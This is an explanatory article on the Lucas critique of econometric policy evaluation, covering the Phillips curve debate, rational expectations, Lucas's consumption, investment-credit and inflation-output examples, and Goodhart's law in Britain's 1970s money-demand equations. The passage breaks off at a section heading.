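# The Lucas critique and models invalidated by their own use

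## How fitted relations came to guide economic policy

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations estimated from data gathered under one economic policy cannot show what a different policy would do, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. A model may therefore fit the past closely and forecast the next quarter well, yet give a government wrong predictions about the effects of a new policy. Designers of AI systems meet a version of this problem when they train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. Lucas's argument, now called the Lucas critique, grew out of the use of large statistical models of national economies in the 1950s and 1960s, and out of a dispute over the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment.

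### Running policies through a model

A macroeconometric model is a set of equations, fitted to national statistics, that together represent a whole economy. Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger published an early American one in 1955, using data for 1929 to 1952. Larger ones followed in the 1960s, including the Wharton model, the Brookings model and one built jointly by the Federal Reserve Board, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. Each equation described one kind of behaviour, such as how household consumption varied with income or how business investment varied with its costs and returns. A "wage-price sector" related wages and prices to unemployment. Economists drew on theory to choose the form of each equation and estimated the numbers in it from past data.

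Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the paper that contains his critique, wrote the general scheme as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here yₜ lists the state of the economy in period t (output, employment, prices and so on), xₜ lists whatever the model takes as given, including taxes and government spending, and εₜ stands for random shocks. The economist estimates the numbers in θ, chooses a path for the policy variables, such as a tax cut next year and no change after that, and computes y forward one period at a time. He then does the same for a rival policy and compares the results. If the fitted consumption equation implies that households spend 80 cents of each extra dollar, for instance, a tax cut of $10 billion adds $8 billion of spending in the first round, and the other equations give the resulting changes in jobs, wages, prices and further income. To find the long-run relation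 between inflation and unemployment, the economist could simulate a range of policies and plot average inflation and unemployment under each.

The comparison is meaningful only if θ stays the same when the policy changes. A fitted relation, which economists also call a reduced form, is a statistical relation estimated from past data, with no claim about why it holds. A structural parameter is a number describing preferences, technology or constraints that is supposed to stay the same when policy changes. The amount of wheat a field yields per ton of fertiliser is plausibly structural. It is doubtful that the 80 cents is, since a household may well spend less of a tax cut that it expects to lose next year. Users of these models treated all of θ as structural.

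### From Phillips's curve to a menu of choices

The relation at the centre of the later quarrel began as economic history. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, set British wage growth against unemployment for each year from 1861 to 1913. He reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, while workers resist cuts when many are, so that the relation should be steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high. He sorted the years into six bands by their unemployment, averaged each band, and fitted a curve to the six averages:

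wage growth = 9.638 × U⁻¹·³⁹⁴ − 0.900,

where U is the unemployment rate and both quantities are in per cent. At 2% unemployment the formula gives wage growth of about 2.8% a year, and at 5½% it gives roughly zero.

The curve did well on years that Phillips had not used to fit it. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94%, for which the formula implies that wages would fall by 0.56% a year; they fell by 0.60%. With unemployment lagged by seven months, the curve gave wage increases of 4.5%, 6.8% and 8.0% for 1954, 1955 and 1956, and the actual increases were 4.4%, 6.9% and 7.9%. Phillips could also explain the large misses. In 1951 wages rose by 10.5%, twice what the curve implied, after devaluation and the Korean War had driven up import prices, and he had made an exception for such years at the outset.

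The 1920s result deserves some weight because the British government was then deliberately holding down demand to return to the gold standard at the pre-war parity, and the pre-war relation still held. Phillips concluded that a study of the earlier data would have predicted the outcome of that policy fairly accurately. He also calculated that, with productivity growing at 2% a year, prices would be stable with unemployment a little under 2½%. He called his conclusions tentative.

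Two years later, Samuelson and Solow (1960), both at MIT, tried the exercise on the United States in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* and found a much less regular pattern. From 1933 to 1941 wages rose, or failed to fall, despite mass unemployment. The other years showed a pattern, but it seemed to have shifted. Early in the century manufacturing wages levelled off at 4 or 5% unemployment, whereas after 1946 that seemed to require about 8%. They converted wage growth into price inflation by allowing for productivity growth of 2½% a year, and drew a smooth curve that they described as a "menu of choice", which made the past relation look like a set of options open to a government. One marked point on the curve combined stable prices with about 5½% unemployment, and another combined 3% unemployment with prices rising by about 4½% a year.

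Samuelson and Solow hedged this heavily. They called the figures guesses, confined them to the next few years, and warned that policy itself might move the curve. A long period of slack demand could improve the trade-off by lowering people's expectations of wage growth, or worsen it by leaving some workers unemployable. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, found that economists writing about the article in the 1960s had not read it as a case for inflation, although later writers often credit it with presenting a stable curve that governments could exploit. The trade-off's influence did not depend on the article. As Lucas pointed out, it had been part of the wage-price equations since the Klein-Goldberger model of 1955, and it was carried into each new generation of forecasting models with little change.

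The 1960 article also illustrates the problem of identification, which recurs throughout the subject. Identification is the question of whether the available data could, in principle, single out one value of a parameter. Samuelson and Solow wanted to know how far unions and firms had pushed prices up in the 1950s and how far strong demand had pulled them up. Either cause could make wages rise first and prices follow. Unions could push wages up, or a burst of government spending could raise the demand for labour, with wages responding quickly and firms then marking up their higher costs. More years of the same national totals would not separate the two cases. They thought a deliberate squeeze on demand might, though it would put people's jobs at risk.

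### Why lasting inflation would not buy lasting employment

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that policymakers could not keep unemployment low indefinitely by accepting higher inflation, because workers and employers care about what a wage will buy. Friedman made the argument in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968, and Phelps made it in articles of the same period. Friedman's "natural rate" of unemployment is the level to which the economy returns when people's expectations of inflation are correct. It depends on things like how easily workers can move and how much it costs to find out about vacancies, and a steady rise in all prices changes none of these.

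According to the online economics library Econlib, expansionary policy raises prices and money wages. Workers notice the higher pay before they notice that prices have risen more than they expected, so they offer more labour and unemployment falls. Eventually they expect the inflation and insist on wages that keep up with it. Unemployment then returns to the natural rate, but inflation stays at its higher level.

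A one-line formula captures this:

U = U* − a(π − πᵉ),

where U* is the natural rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and a measures how strongly surprises affect employment. Take invented values of 5% for U* and ½ for a. If people expect no inflation and the government produces 4%, unemployment drops to 3%. Once people expect 4%, the same 4% leaves unemployment at 5%, and getting back to 3% takes inflation of 8%, then 12%. An economist who had data only from years when πᵉ hardly moved would find a steady relation between inflation and unemployment, and nothing in those data would warn him that it depended on πᵉ. Phelps treated the matter as a choice over time, in which a government sets extra jobs today against the worse options that higher expected inflation will leave it later.

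Economists tested Friedman and Phelps's objection by running simulations on the major models. According to Lucas, the results contradicted it every time, but he considered the tests irrelevant.

Friedman had made the claim in public before his 1968 address, which was only his fullest statement of it, according to a paper by the economist Edward Nelson described in the Conversable Economist blog post *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018). Forder, in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, denies that the address was aimed at the Phillips curve and argues that Friedman wanted to make the case for rules over discretion. A policy rule, or regime, is the regular way policy responds to circumstances, such as raising interest rates whenever inflation goes above 2%, while a decision to raise them this March is a single action. Whatever Friedman's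 aim was, the distinction matters for his mechanism because people can learn a rule and come to expect its results.

### Muth and the farmer's forecast

The Friedman-Phelps objection does not specify how people form their expectations of inflation. Economists of the time usually assumed a formula, such as a weighted average of past inflation. In a model with such a formula, a government can keep surprising the public forever by raising inflation faster than the average catches up.

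Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, had already proposed a different account, in which expectations "are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Within such a model, people's forecasts match the true probabilities that the model implies. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, Muth started from the "cobweb" account of price cycles.

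Potatoes were dear last year. If every farmer expects last year's price again, they all plant more, the harvest swamps the market, and the price collapses. The next year they all plant too little. Such farmers make the same mistake over and over, and any one of them who noticed could profit by planting against the crowd. Muth wrote the market down as follows. Let p be the price and pᵉ the price farmers expect at planting time, both measured as distances from the normal level. Buyers take β fewer units for each unit that the price goes up. Farmers grow γ more units for each unit that the expected price goes up, plus an amount u that depends on the weather. When the market clears,

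p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β.

If γ/β is 0.8 and farmers expect a price 10 above normal, then in average weather they bring about a price 8 below normal. Because the effects of weather average out to zero, the only forecast that stays right on average when farmers act on it is pᵉ = 0, the normal price. Weather will still make that forecast wrong every year, but in ways farmers could not have foreseen.

Muth claimed only that farmers' forecasting errors do not lean systematically to one side. Farmers need not solve equations, forecast accurately or agree with one another. He also showed that when a disturbance persists, as a lasting change in growing methods would, past prices do carry information, and the best forecast is a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the slopes of supply and demand. So even where farmers seem to follow a fixed formula, it suits only the market as it stands,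 and a sensible farmer will stop using it if the government begins to guarantee a minimum price. According to lecture slides from Boston University's *Rational Expectations*, economists at first largely ignored Muth's paper. It became central to macroeconomics only later.

### Forecasting and changing the policy

A forecaster who expects the present policy to continue can use a fitted relation without knowing why it holds, as long as its causes persist. A minister weighing a new policy wants to know what would happen under a policy other than the one in force (a counterfactual). The reasons the relation holds matter a great deal for answering that question.

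Fort Knox, the Kentucky depository where the United States government keeps much of its gold, shows the difference between forecasting and policy advice. No one has ever robbed it, so a line fitted to yearly robberies against yearly spending on guards is flat at zero. The line gives an excellent forecast for next year if the guards stay, but it is useless for deciding whether to dismiss them, because thieves stay away on account of the guards and would reconsider if the guards left. The record also has an identification problem, since it contains no unguarded years, and a longer record of the same kind would not help.

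In the 1940s and 1950s, Trygve Haavelmo and Jacob Marschak had drawn much the same distinction between forecasting and evaluating policy, so the builders of the 1960s models had in principle been warned. But the standard theory of policy did not separate the two tasks. If θ is fixed, a model that forecasts accurately can also be trusted on policy, and the models did forecast well. Lucas noticed that this was partly because forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They often refitted the wage and price equations, and when an equation had predicted too high for several periods in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average miss. This adjustment made the Wharton group's actual forecasts more accurate than those from the published version of its model. The practice is sensible for forecasting the next quarter, but it gives no reason to believe a ten-year simulation of a policy that nobody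 has tried.

### The 1970s

In the 1970s American inflation and unemployment rose together, a combination known as stagflation. Inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and more than 14% in March 1980. According to the menu of 1960, such rates should have come with very low unemployment, but they did not. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) write in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* that the Phillips curve seemed to have vanished from the data.

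Many economists took this as proof of what Friedman, Phelps and Lucas had said. The timing gives that view some support. Lucas had drafted his paper by 1973, before the worst of the inflation, and could already observe that fitted Phillips curves had roughly tracked its first phase but missed the shift that followed. But Goutsmedt and colleagues show that the builders of the criticised models did not concede. Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein questioned whether changes in policy regime, and people's responses to them, could explain what had happened, and looked for other causes.

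Defenders of the Phillips curve could reasonably argue that it had failed only where Phillips expected it to. In 1958 he had made an exception for years when import prices rose steeply, and the oil price rise of 1973–74 was that kind of shock. But the shock followed years of inflation that people had had time to get used to, which could also have contributed to the failure. It is hard to tell from national totals for inflation and unemployment how much each was to blame, much as Samuelson and Solow had found with the inflation of the 1950s.

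## Lucas's argument that policy changes the relations it relies on

Lucas set aside errors in estimating how an economy works and compared its true structure before a change of policy with its true structure afterward. If the two differ, an economist who knew the old structure exactly would still get the effects of the new policy wrong. The case against the 1960s models therefore does not depend on bad data, careless estimation, or who was right about the inflation of the 1970s.

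### Why the parameters depend on the policy

Users of the scheme yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ) held the fitted numbers θ fixed and treated policy x as "arbitrary", meaning that they could feed in any path of taxes or spending. Lucas objected that these two assumptions conflict. The equations in F describe decisions, such as how much a household saves or how many machines a firm orders, and nearly all of them depend on what people think will happen next. A household cannot work out how much to save if it knows only that future taxes may follow any path. It needs some view of future taxes, and the coefficients in the economist's saving equation reflect that view. Anyone who holds θ fixed while changing the policy therefore assumes that people keep their old view of taxes after taxes begin to behave differently.

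His replacement has two equations. In the first, policy follows a rule,

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ),

where λ lists the numbers that define the rule and ηₜ stands for random departures from it. If a central bank raises its interest rate by 1½ points for every point of inflation above target, the 1½ belongs to λ. The second equation is the old one with a single alteration:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ).

Changing policy now means changing λ, which alters both the path of the policy variables x and the behaviour summed up in θ. The old method captured only the first effect. To capture both, an economist has to learn the function θ(λ), which describes how behaviour varies from one rule to another. This is much harder than measuring θ under one rule.

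Besides adjusting their equations, forecasters made little use of data from before 1947, although annual figures back to 1929 were easy to get. If θ were fixed, those extra years could only have helped. Lucas described what forecasters were doing with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ takes a small random step each period. If a coefficient stands at 0.80 and a typical step is 0.01 a quarter, a forecast for next quarter will hardly suffer. Over ten years the typical drift is about 0.06, and it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. A model can therefore forecast next quarter well and still be useless for predicting the economy's long-run behaviour. Lucas suspected that much of the drift was not random but came from people adapting to changed circumstances, though he thought some of it, such as the effect of new technology on production, probably had nothing to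 do with expectations.

Lucas and Thomas Sargent of the University of Minnesota restate this argument in a later paper, *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*. They argue that past data alone can give reliable estimates only of a fitted relation, and that infinitely many sets of structural parameters are compatible with that relation. A forecaster doesn't need to choose among them, but someone comparing policies has to know which parameters will stay the same and how the others will change.

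### The syllogism and its premises

At the end of the 1976 paper, Lucas reduced his argument to what he called a single syllogism. The first premise is that an econometric model consists of the optimal decision rules of the people in the economy. The second is that these rules change systematically when the variables people have to forecast, such as wages, taxes or prices, behave differently. He concluded that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models.

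Lucas's conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that the policy change alters something people are trying to forecast and that they notice the change. A large change in income tax almost certainly meets both conditions, but most households might never hear of a technical change in how a central bank manages bank reserves. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud made a similar objection. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, he held that people take account of changes in economic policy only when the changes affect them directly.

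The first premise is open to doubt too. Some households spend out of habit, without solving any planning problem, and their habits may persist for years after a policy changes. The syllogism also doesn't establish how much coefficients will change. A coefficient that moves from 0.80 to 0.79 has changed systematically, but by too little to matter for policy.

Economists disputed how much the logic could settle on its own. In the encyclopaedia entry *Lucas Critique*, Ljungqvist (2018) presents it as a classic fallacy to use the Phillips curve as a structural trade-off. Goutsmedt and colleagues think this reading leaves out half of the critique, which also implied the historical claim that a change of policy had changed people's behaviour and so produced the stagflation. Franco Modigliani, one of the Keynesians they discuss, did not object in principle to the idea that people react to policy,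 but he objected to how Lucas and his allies applied it. Malinvaud complained that their small illustrative models showed a possibility that nobody had tested. Lucas and Sargent themselves agreed that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question. If so, the size of the effects in the three examples of 1976 matters as much as their existence.

### Consumption: one equation for two kinds of tax cut

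The first example uses Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fraction k of their "permanent income", the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven one they expect. Write m for income, d for the factor by which a household discounts each further year, and Eₜ for its expectation in year t. Then

permanent income = (1 − d)(mₜ + d·Eₜmₜ₊₁ + d²·Eₜmₜ₊₂ + …).

The household has to guess how much of a change in income will last. Muth had worked out the best guess for a household whose income is a mixture of lasting random steps and one-year blips. It should forecast every future year with the same weighted average of its present and past incomes, with weights that shrink by a factor h for each year further back. Putting that forecast into the formula gives the equation that an economist would fit:

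cₜ = k(1 − dh)mₜ + kd(1 − h)(h·mₜ₋₁ + h²·mₜ₋₂ + …) + noise,

where c is consumption. An economist who watched such a household for many years would find that this equation described it well, whether he had derived it from theory or hit on it by trial and error.

If the government gives the household an extra $1,000 a year and announces that the increase is permanent, the household's permanent income rises by $1,000 at once. With k at 0.9, it spends another $900 in the first year. The fitted equation predicts a much smaller increase, because past rises in income were usually partly temporary. *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy* (Taylor, 2013) shows that the equation implies only a fraction 1 − dh of the true first-period effect. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a smoothing weight of 0.7, that fraction is 0.335, so the equation forecasts about $302 of extra spending in the first year,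 $481 in the second, $607 in the third and $876 in the tenth.

That error fades, but Lucas also considered a supplement that keeps growing, for which the error persists in the long run. A household that knows its supplement will grow by 2% a year spends some of the growth in advance. With the same values of d and h, the fitted equation's prediction settles at about 59% of the true response.

The fitted equation errs in the opposite direction if the household knows the $1,000 will come only once. Permanent income then rises by just $50 and spending by $45, but the equation again predicts that spending will rise by $302 in the first year, nearly seven times the correct amount. For a permanent tax cut, the same $302 is a third of the correct amount. The prediction is the same in both cases because the equation includes income but not how long the income will last.

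The American government's 2008 tax rebates come close to the windfall case. Taylor related monthly consumer spending from January 2000 to October 2008 to rebate payments and to other disposable income separately, controlling for the previous month's spending. A dollar of other income was associated with about 21 cents of extra spending in the same month, and a dollar of rebate with about 5 cents, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. An equation with one coefficient for all income would have missed this difference. The evidence comes from a single episode, and the worsening recession could have hidden some of the rebates' effect. The rebate estimate also rises to about 8 cents when the equation includes the price of oil, but the difference is still in the direction that the permanent-income theory implies.

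A third policy in the paper shows most plainly how θ depends on λ. The government adds random bonuses and levies that average zero to the household's income. Blips now make up more of the changes the household sees, so it should give less weight to any one year's income. Under Muth's formula, doubling the variance of the blips raises h from 0.70 to about 0.78, and the amount the household spends in the first year from an extra dollar falls from 0.335k to about 0.26k. The variance chosen by the government is part of λ and the smoothing weight h is part of θ, while k and d do not change. An economist who knows how h depends on that variance can write down the new consumption equation before the policy begins. Lucas had this in mind when he called the old equation's forecast "correctibly incorrect".

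### Investment: a credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit lets a firm deduct part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such policies in 1967, and Lucas considered their work the best of its kind. But their method treated every tax change as permanent. A government that wants to use the credit against recessions needs firms to see it as temporary, so that they bring their orders forward.

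The size of the error follows from a firm's break-even condition. Let a machine cost 1, let ψ be the rate of the credit, r the yearly cost of capital and δ the share of a machine that wears out in a year. A firm that buys now pays 1 − ψₜ. Next year it still has 1 − δ of a machine, but anyone can then buy new equipment at that year's price after credit, so what is left is worth (1 − δ)(1 − ψₜ₊₁). To break even, the machine must earn

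R = (1 + r)(1 − ψₜ) − (1 − δ)(1 − Eₜψₜ₊₁)

during the year. The industry adds machines until the extra output has driven the product's price down to the point where a machine earns exactly R. With a straight-line demand curve, the increase in the desired stock of machines is proportional to the fall in R, and so the fall in R measures the strength of a credit. (The original also has a tax on profits, which scales every case alike.)

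Suppose the credit switches on and off at random. Let q be the chance that a credit absent this year will be available next year, and p the chance that one available this year will continue. When the credit switches on, R falls by

ψ[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)].

If nobody expected the credit and everyone now believes it is permanent, q is 0 and p is 1, and the bracket reduces to r + δ. Hall and Jorgenson implicitly assumed this case. If the credit comes every other year, q is 1 and p is 0, and the bracket becomes 2 + r − δ. With their figures of r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the bracket is 0.29 in the first case and 1.99 in the second, about 7 times as large. Lucas thought it more realistic to assume that a credit stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one year. Then q is 1/5 and p is 0, and the bracket is 1.31, about 4.5 times its value for a permanent credit.

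In dollars, for a $100 machine and a 10% credit, the yearly earnings needed to break even are:

| Type of credit | Credit off | Credit on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

A permanent credit helps a firm only modestly, because it also lowers the value of the machine the firm will own next year. The firm pays $90 for a machine that will then be worth $76.50. If the credit is about to end, the same $90 buys a machine that will be worth $85.

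The first column of figures shows that firms need higher earnings in years without a credit when they know it may come back. Its return would cut the value of the equipment they already own, so they invest less in those years than they would in a country that never offered a credit. Part of the rise in investment when the credit returns therefore makes up for a shortfall that the policy caused. For this reason, Lucas warned that his formula compares years with and without the credit in an economy used to the policy, and does not measure the effect of introducing it.

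The ratios of 7 and 4.5 are rough. They are based on the assumption that firms reach their desired stock of machines within one year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to lower the ratio somewhat. They also depend on the length of the period. If the every-other-period case is run in quarters, with r and δ divided by four, the ratio is about 28. Lucas claimed only that the stimulus might be "several times greater" than Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied, and the calculation supports that. In this example the fitted model understated the policy's effect, so the critique does not always show policy to be weaker than the models implied, as is commonly thought.

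Lucas did not offer a corrected estimate for the actual American investment tax credit of 1962. To do so, he would have needed to know how long firms expected the credit to last and whether they expected it to return. Because the policy was new, firms had little evidence on which to base those expectations.

### The Phillips curve: a trade-off that exists only for surprises

In the third example, sellers in many separate towns sell the same good. Each seller sees the price in his own town but not the general price level. A high local price may mean that local demand is strong, in which case he gains by working more, or that all prices have risen, in which case working more brings no real gain. He has to guess how much of the high price comes from each cause.

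Write pᵢ for the price in town i, p for the general price level and p̄ for the level that sellers expected beforehand, all in logarithms, so that small differences are approximately percentages. Sellers know that the general level varies around p̄ with variance σ², and that local prices vary around the general level with variance τ². If both kinds of variation are normal, the best estimate of the general level is

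pᵉ = (1 − s)pᵢ + s·p̄, where s = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

A seller whose output responds to the apparent relative price with strength b produces b(pᵢ − pᵉ) more than normal, which equals s·b(pᵢ − p̄). Averaged over many towns, the local differences cancel out, leaving

output above normal = s·b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ the inflation that sellers expected.

If b, τ² and σ² all equal 1, s is 0.5. If sellers expect 2% inflation and one of them sees his own price rise by 6%, he attributes half of the unexpected 4 points to general inflation and half to local demand, so he produces 2% more than normal. If prices have in fact risen by 6% everywhere, every seller makes the same mistake and the whole economy produces 2% more than normal.

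An economist with data from years in which sellers expected about 2% will find the line

output above normal = 0.5π − 1,

apart from whatever else disturbs output. The line is stable, and it seems to offer 2% more output in exchange for inflation of 6%. Suppose the government accepts, and sellers come to expect 6%. The constant in the equation moves from −1 to −3, and at 6% inflation output is exactly normal. The slope is still 0.5, so there is still a relation between inflation and output in the data, but the extra output has gone.

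The slope can change too. If the government makes demand more erratic and σ² rises from 1 to 3, s drops to 0.25 and the slope falls with it. Sellers respond half as much to a high price because they have learned that it usually means inflation. Lucas expected b to be fairly stable, since it depends on things like how easily sellers can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with demand policy. But σ² will certainly increase when demand becomes more volatile. The theory therefore predicts that output should respond less to inflation where inflation is harder to predict, which Lucas had already tested in a comparison of countries published in 1973.

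The same model explains why he dismissed the simulations that seemed to refute Friedman and Phelps. Economists often allowed for slow adjustment by including past inflation in the equation and adding up the coefficients to get a long-run trade-off. Suppose that a fraction ρ of each year's inflation carries over into the next, and that sellers know this. The correct equation then has a coefficient of s·b on this year's inflation and −ρ·s·b on last year's. With ρ at 0.6 and the slope at 0.5, the coefficients add up to 0.2, which looks like a permanent output gain of 0.2 per cent for every point of inflation. In the model, however, steady inflation yields no extra output once sellers expect it. The sum of the coefficients reflects how inflation behaved during the sample, and a new policy changes that behaviour.

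Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) objects that the example is too special to prove much. The example has only one good and every market clears, so output can depart from normal only when people misjudge the general price level. The post compares generalizing from this to drawing an equilateral triangle and concluding that all triangles have equal sides. In a richer model, extra sales in one market would raise demand in others, and the post conjectures, without working it out, that average output might then depend on the price level after all.

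This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the example as proof that no lasting trade-off exists in real economies. Lucas's 1976 paper made a narrower point. Economists had inferred from a stable fitted curve that a government could use it. The example describes a coherent economy with a stable fitted curve that no government can use, which is enough to show that the inference is unsafe. It does not show whether the American economy resembled that one.

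### Announced rules and unannounced actions

Lucas rejected the hope that fitted models could still guide policy in the short run, calling it "both false and misleading" and giving a reason for each word. A practical adviser could accept all three examples and still argue that behaviour changes slowly, so a fitted model should be roughly right about a new policy for the first few quarters, and somebody will have refitted it by then.

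The hope is false because some policies change behaviour at once. Suppose the government imposes a one-year surcharge of $1,000 on a household that brings home $50,000 and spends $45,000 of it. With the figures used above for consumption, the household cuts its spending by about $45. The share of disposable income it spends rises from 90% to 91.7%, so the coefficient changes in the first year. The fitted equation would have predicted a $302 fall in spending. The hope is also misleading because slow changes still matter. An adviser who looks only at the first two years of an inflation leaves out the worse options that Phelps had warned would follow.

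The second reason is stronger. People hardly need to learn anything about a one-year surcharge because they know from the start when it will end, but many policies are not like that. Elsewhere in the paper, Lucas granted that people would adapt slowly in most cases. An adviser can therefore still make some use of short-term forecasts, provided that he does not present them as forecasts of the policy's eventual effect.

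The economist Franklin Fisher had raised a related doubt, that a government might be able to fool everyone some of the time even if it could not fool everyone all of the time. Lucas agreed, but replied that this did not help the forecaster. If people misunderstand a policy, their response depends on their mistaken beliefs, and neither the permanent-income theory nor the fitted equation shows what those beliefs are.

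Whether an economist can evaluate a policy change therefore depends on how the government makes it. If the government announces a new rule, discusses it in public and keeps to it, people can work out what the rule means for them, and an economist who knows the rule may be able to calculate their response. If it makes a series of decisions with no declared pattern, people discover the new policy only gradually, and perhaps mostly as extra noise. In the example of the sellers, σ² rises by an amount that nobody can state in advance, so the response cannot be computed beforehand, though it may still be large. Lucas thought this limit would apply to future models as well as to those of his own day.

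Lucas argued that data can at best support comparisons between rules, so nobody could establish from data that a capable official with a free hand would outperform every rule. But he said he knew of no theoretical argument against that possibility, and he denied claiming that rules give better results than discretion. He assumed only that the public and the economist share a view of what the public has to forecast, not that people understand a new policy immediately.

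According to Taylor, the paper gave many economists the impression that evaluating monetary policy was a "mission impossible", and tended to draw them away from the subject. He considers this a misreading, because each of the paper's three examples includes a method for getting the right answer. The method requires more knowledge than the old one, since the economist must separate the parts of behaviour that depend on the policy rule from those that do not. Economists later developed ways of estimating the parts that do not depend on the rule.

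Lucas ended with the political conclusion that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He added that this fits well with a preference for democratic decision-making. The advice applies only to governments that want to forecast the response. Others are free to surprise people, and in the model of the sellers a surprise does raise output for a while.

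The effect of an announced policy also depends on whether people believe it. Suppose that sellers expect inflation of 6%, and the government announces that it will bring inflation down to 2% and does so. If sellers believed the announcement, output stays at its normal level. If they did not, and the slope is 0.5, output falls 2% below normal. The rule and the announcement are the same in both cases, so an economist who wants to predict output has to find out whether sellers believed the announcement.

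## Goodhart's law and the failure of British money-demand equations

In the early 1970s, British officials encountered a version of Lucas's problem with their money-demand equations. Money demand is the amount people and firms choose to hold as cash and bank deposits rather than as bonds or other assets. It rises with incomes and prices, because people and firms have larger payments to make, and falls when other assets pay more interest, because they forgo that interest by holding money. A central bank that knows the size of these responses can work out which interest rate would keep money growth at its target.

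The Bank of England had more than one measure of money. M1 covered cash and current accounts. M3 added fixed-term deposits that earned interest, including companies' very large "wholesale" deposits.

### Confidence in the equations, and an early warning

In June 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett reviewed the evidence in *The importance of money*. They reported that most estimates of the interest elasticity of money demand lay between −0.1 and −1.0, so a rise in interest rates from 4.0% to 4.4% would reduce British money holdings by between £150 million and £1,500 million. Despite this wide range, the equations seemed to fit the data well. In one study of Britain from 1877 to 1961, the equation accounted for 98% of the variation in money holdings. But two series that both grow for decades will match closely even if they are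 unrelated, and the figure fell to 49% when the study's economists compared yearly changes instead. Goodhart and Crockett judged money demand fairly predictable, though probably not enough for short-term policy.

They also explained how the Bank's policy had helped to produce the relation between money and incomes. For years the Bank had tried to keep interest rates steady. When incomes rose, people who were short of cash sold government bonds, and the Bank bought some of them to stop interest rates from jumping, which added to the stock of money. Goodhart and Crockett warned that the relation's past stability did not guarantee that it would last if the authorities chose to "alter the rules of the game".

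Others at the Bank sounded more confident. Needham (2011) collects the Bank's public statements in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*. In March 1972 a Bank study called such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". The study's equation for personal holdings of M3 accounted for 99.7% of the variation. By April 1973 a Bank official was conceding that the old relationships had "not held good more recently".

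### The reform of 1971

Until 1971 the big high-street banks, known as clearing banks, ran a cartel with official support. They all paid interest on deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate. The authorities also capped how much each bank could lend, so banks had little reason to seek extra deposits. The Bank proposed a reform called Competition and Credit Control in May 1971 and put it into effect that September. The reform abolished both the cartel's rates and the lending ceilings. Officials meant to restrain credit through interest rates instead.

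Goodhart had tried that February to forecast the reform's results. In *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), a memoir that draws on the Bank's files, he recalls telling colleagues that M3 would be misleading after the reform. He expected customers to move large and uncertain amounts between bank deposits and other assets, with little meaning for the wider economy. He wanted the Bank to watch M1 instead, and to consider keeping a power to cap the interest banks could offer.

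The paper that the Bank sent to the Treasury toned down the advice about M1 and left out the cap. It relied on the equations for reassurance. Goodhart and Crockett had found no statistically significant effect on M3 when the authorities imposed lending ceilings, so there seemed no reason to expect one from removing them. That might have been right if only the ceilings had gone. But the cartel went too, and under it the gap between lending and deposit rates had been constant throughout the data, so the equations could not show what would happen when that gap changed.

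### Nine misses in ten quarters

The Bank published its own account of what followed in September 1974. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, started from an equation for the money people want to hold:

ln M*ₜ = a₀ + a₁ ln Yₜ + ln Pₜ + a₂ ln(1 + rₜ),

where M* is desired money, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is an interest rate on other assets (some versions had more than one). Because ln P has a coefficient of one, a doubling of all prices doubles the money people want. Holdings then adjust gradually:

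ln Mₜ = g ln Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − g) ln M*ₜ.

For M3 he estimated g at 0.64, which means people close 36% of any gap each quarter. A lasting 1% rise in real income would increase M3 by 0.16% in the first quarter and by 0.45% in the long run.

Hacche fitted the equations to data from the last quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For each forecast he used the actual values of income, prices and interest rates, and of the previous quarter's money stock. This made the test fairly easy, since an error in one quarter could not carry over into the next forecast. If the relation had still held, about one forecast error in twenty would have been larger than twice the equation's standard error, which is the typical size of its errors over the period he fitted.

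| | M1 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974 | about 20% | about 75% |
| Quarters, out of ten, in which the equation predicted too little growth | 7 | 9 |
| Quarters in which the error exceeded two standard errors | 2 | 8 |

The equation for companies' holdings of M3 had the largest error, more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973. Personal holdings stayed close to the forecasts until early 1973, then diverged from them too.

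The M3 forecasts failed but the M1 forecasts did not. A general failure of the method would probably have affected both, so the problem seems to have come from the interest-bearing deposits that M3 included and M1 left out.

### Banks that had begun to bid

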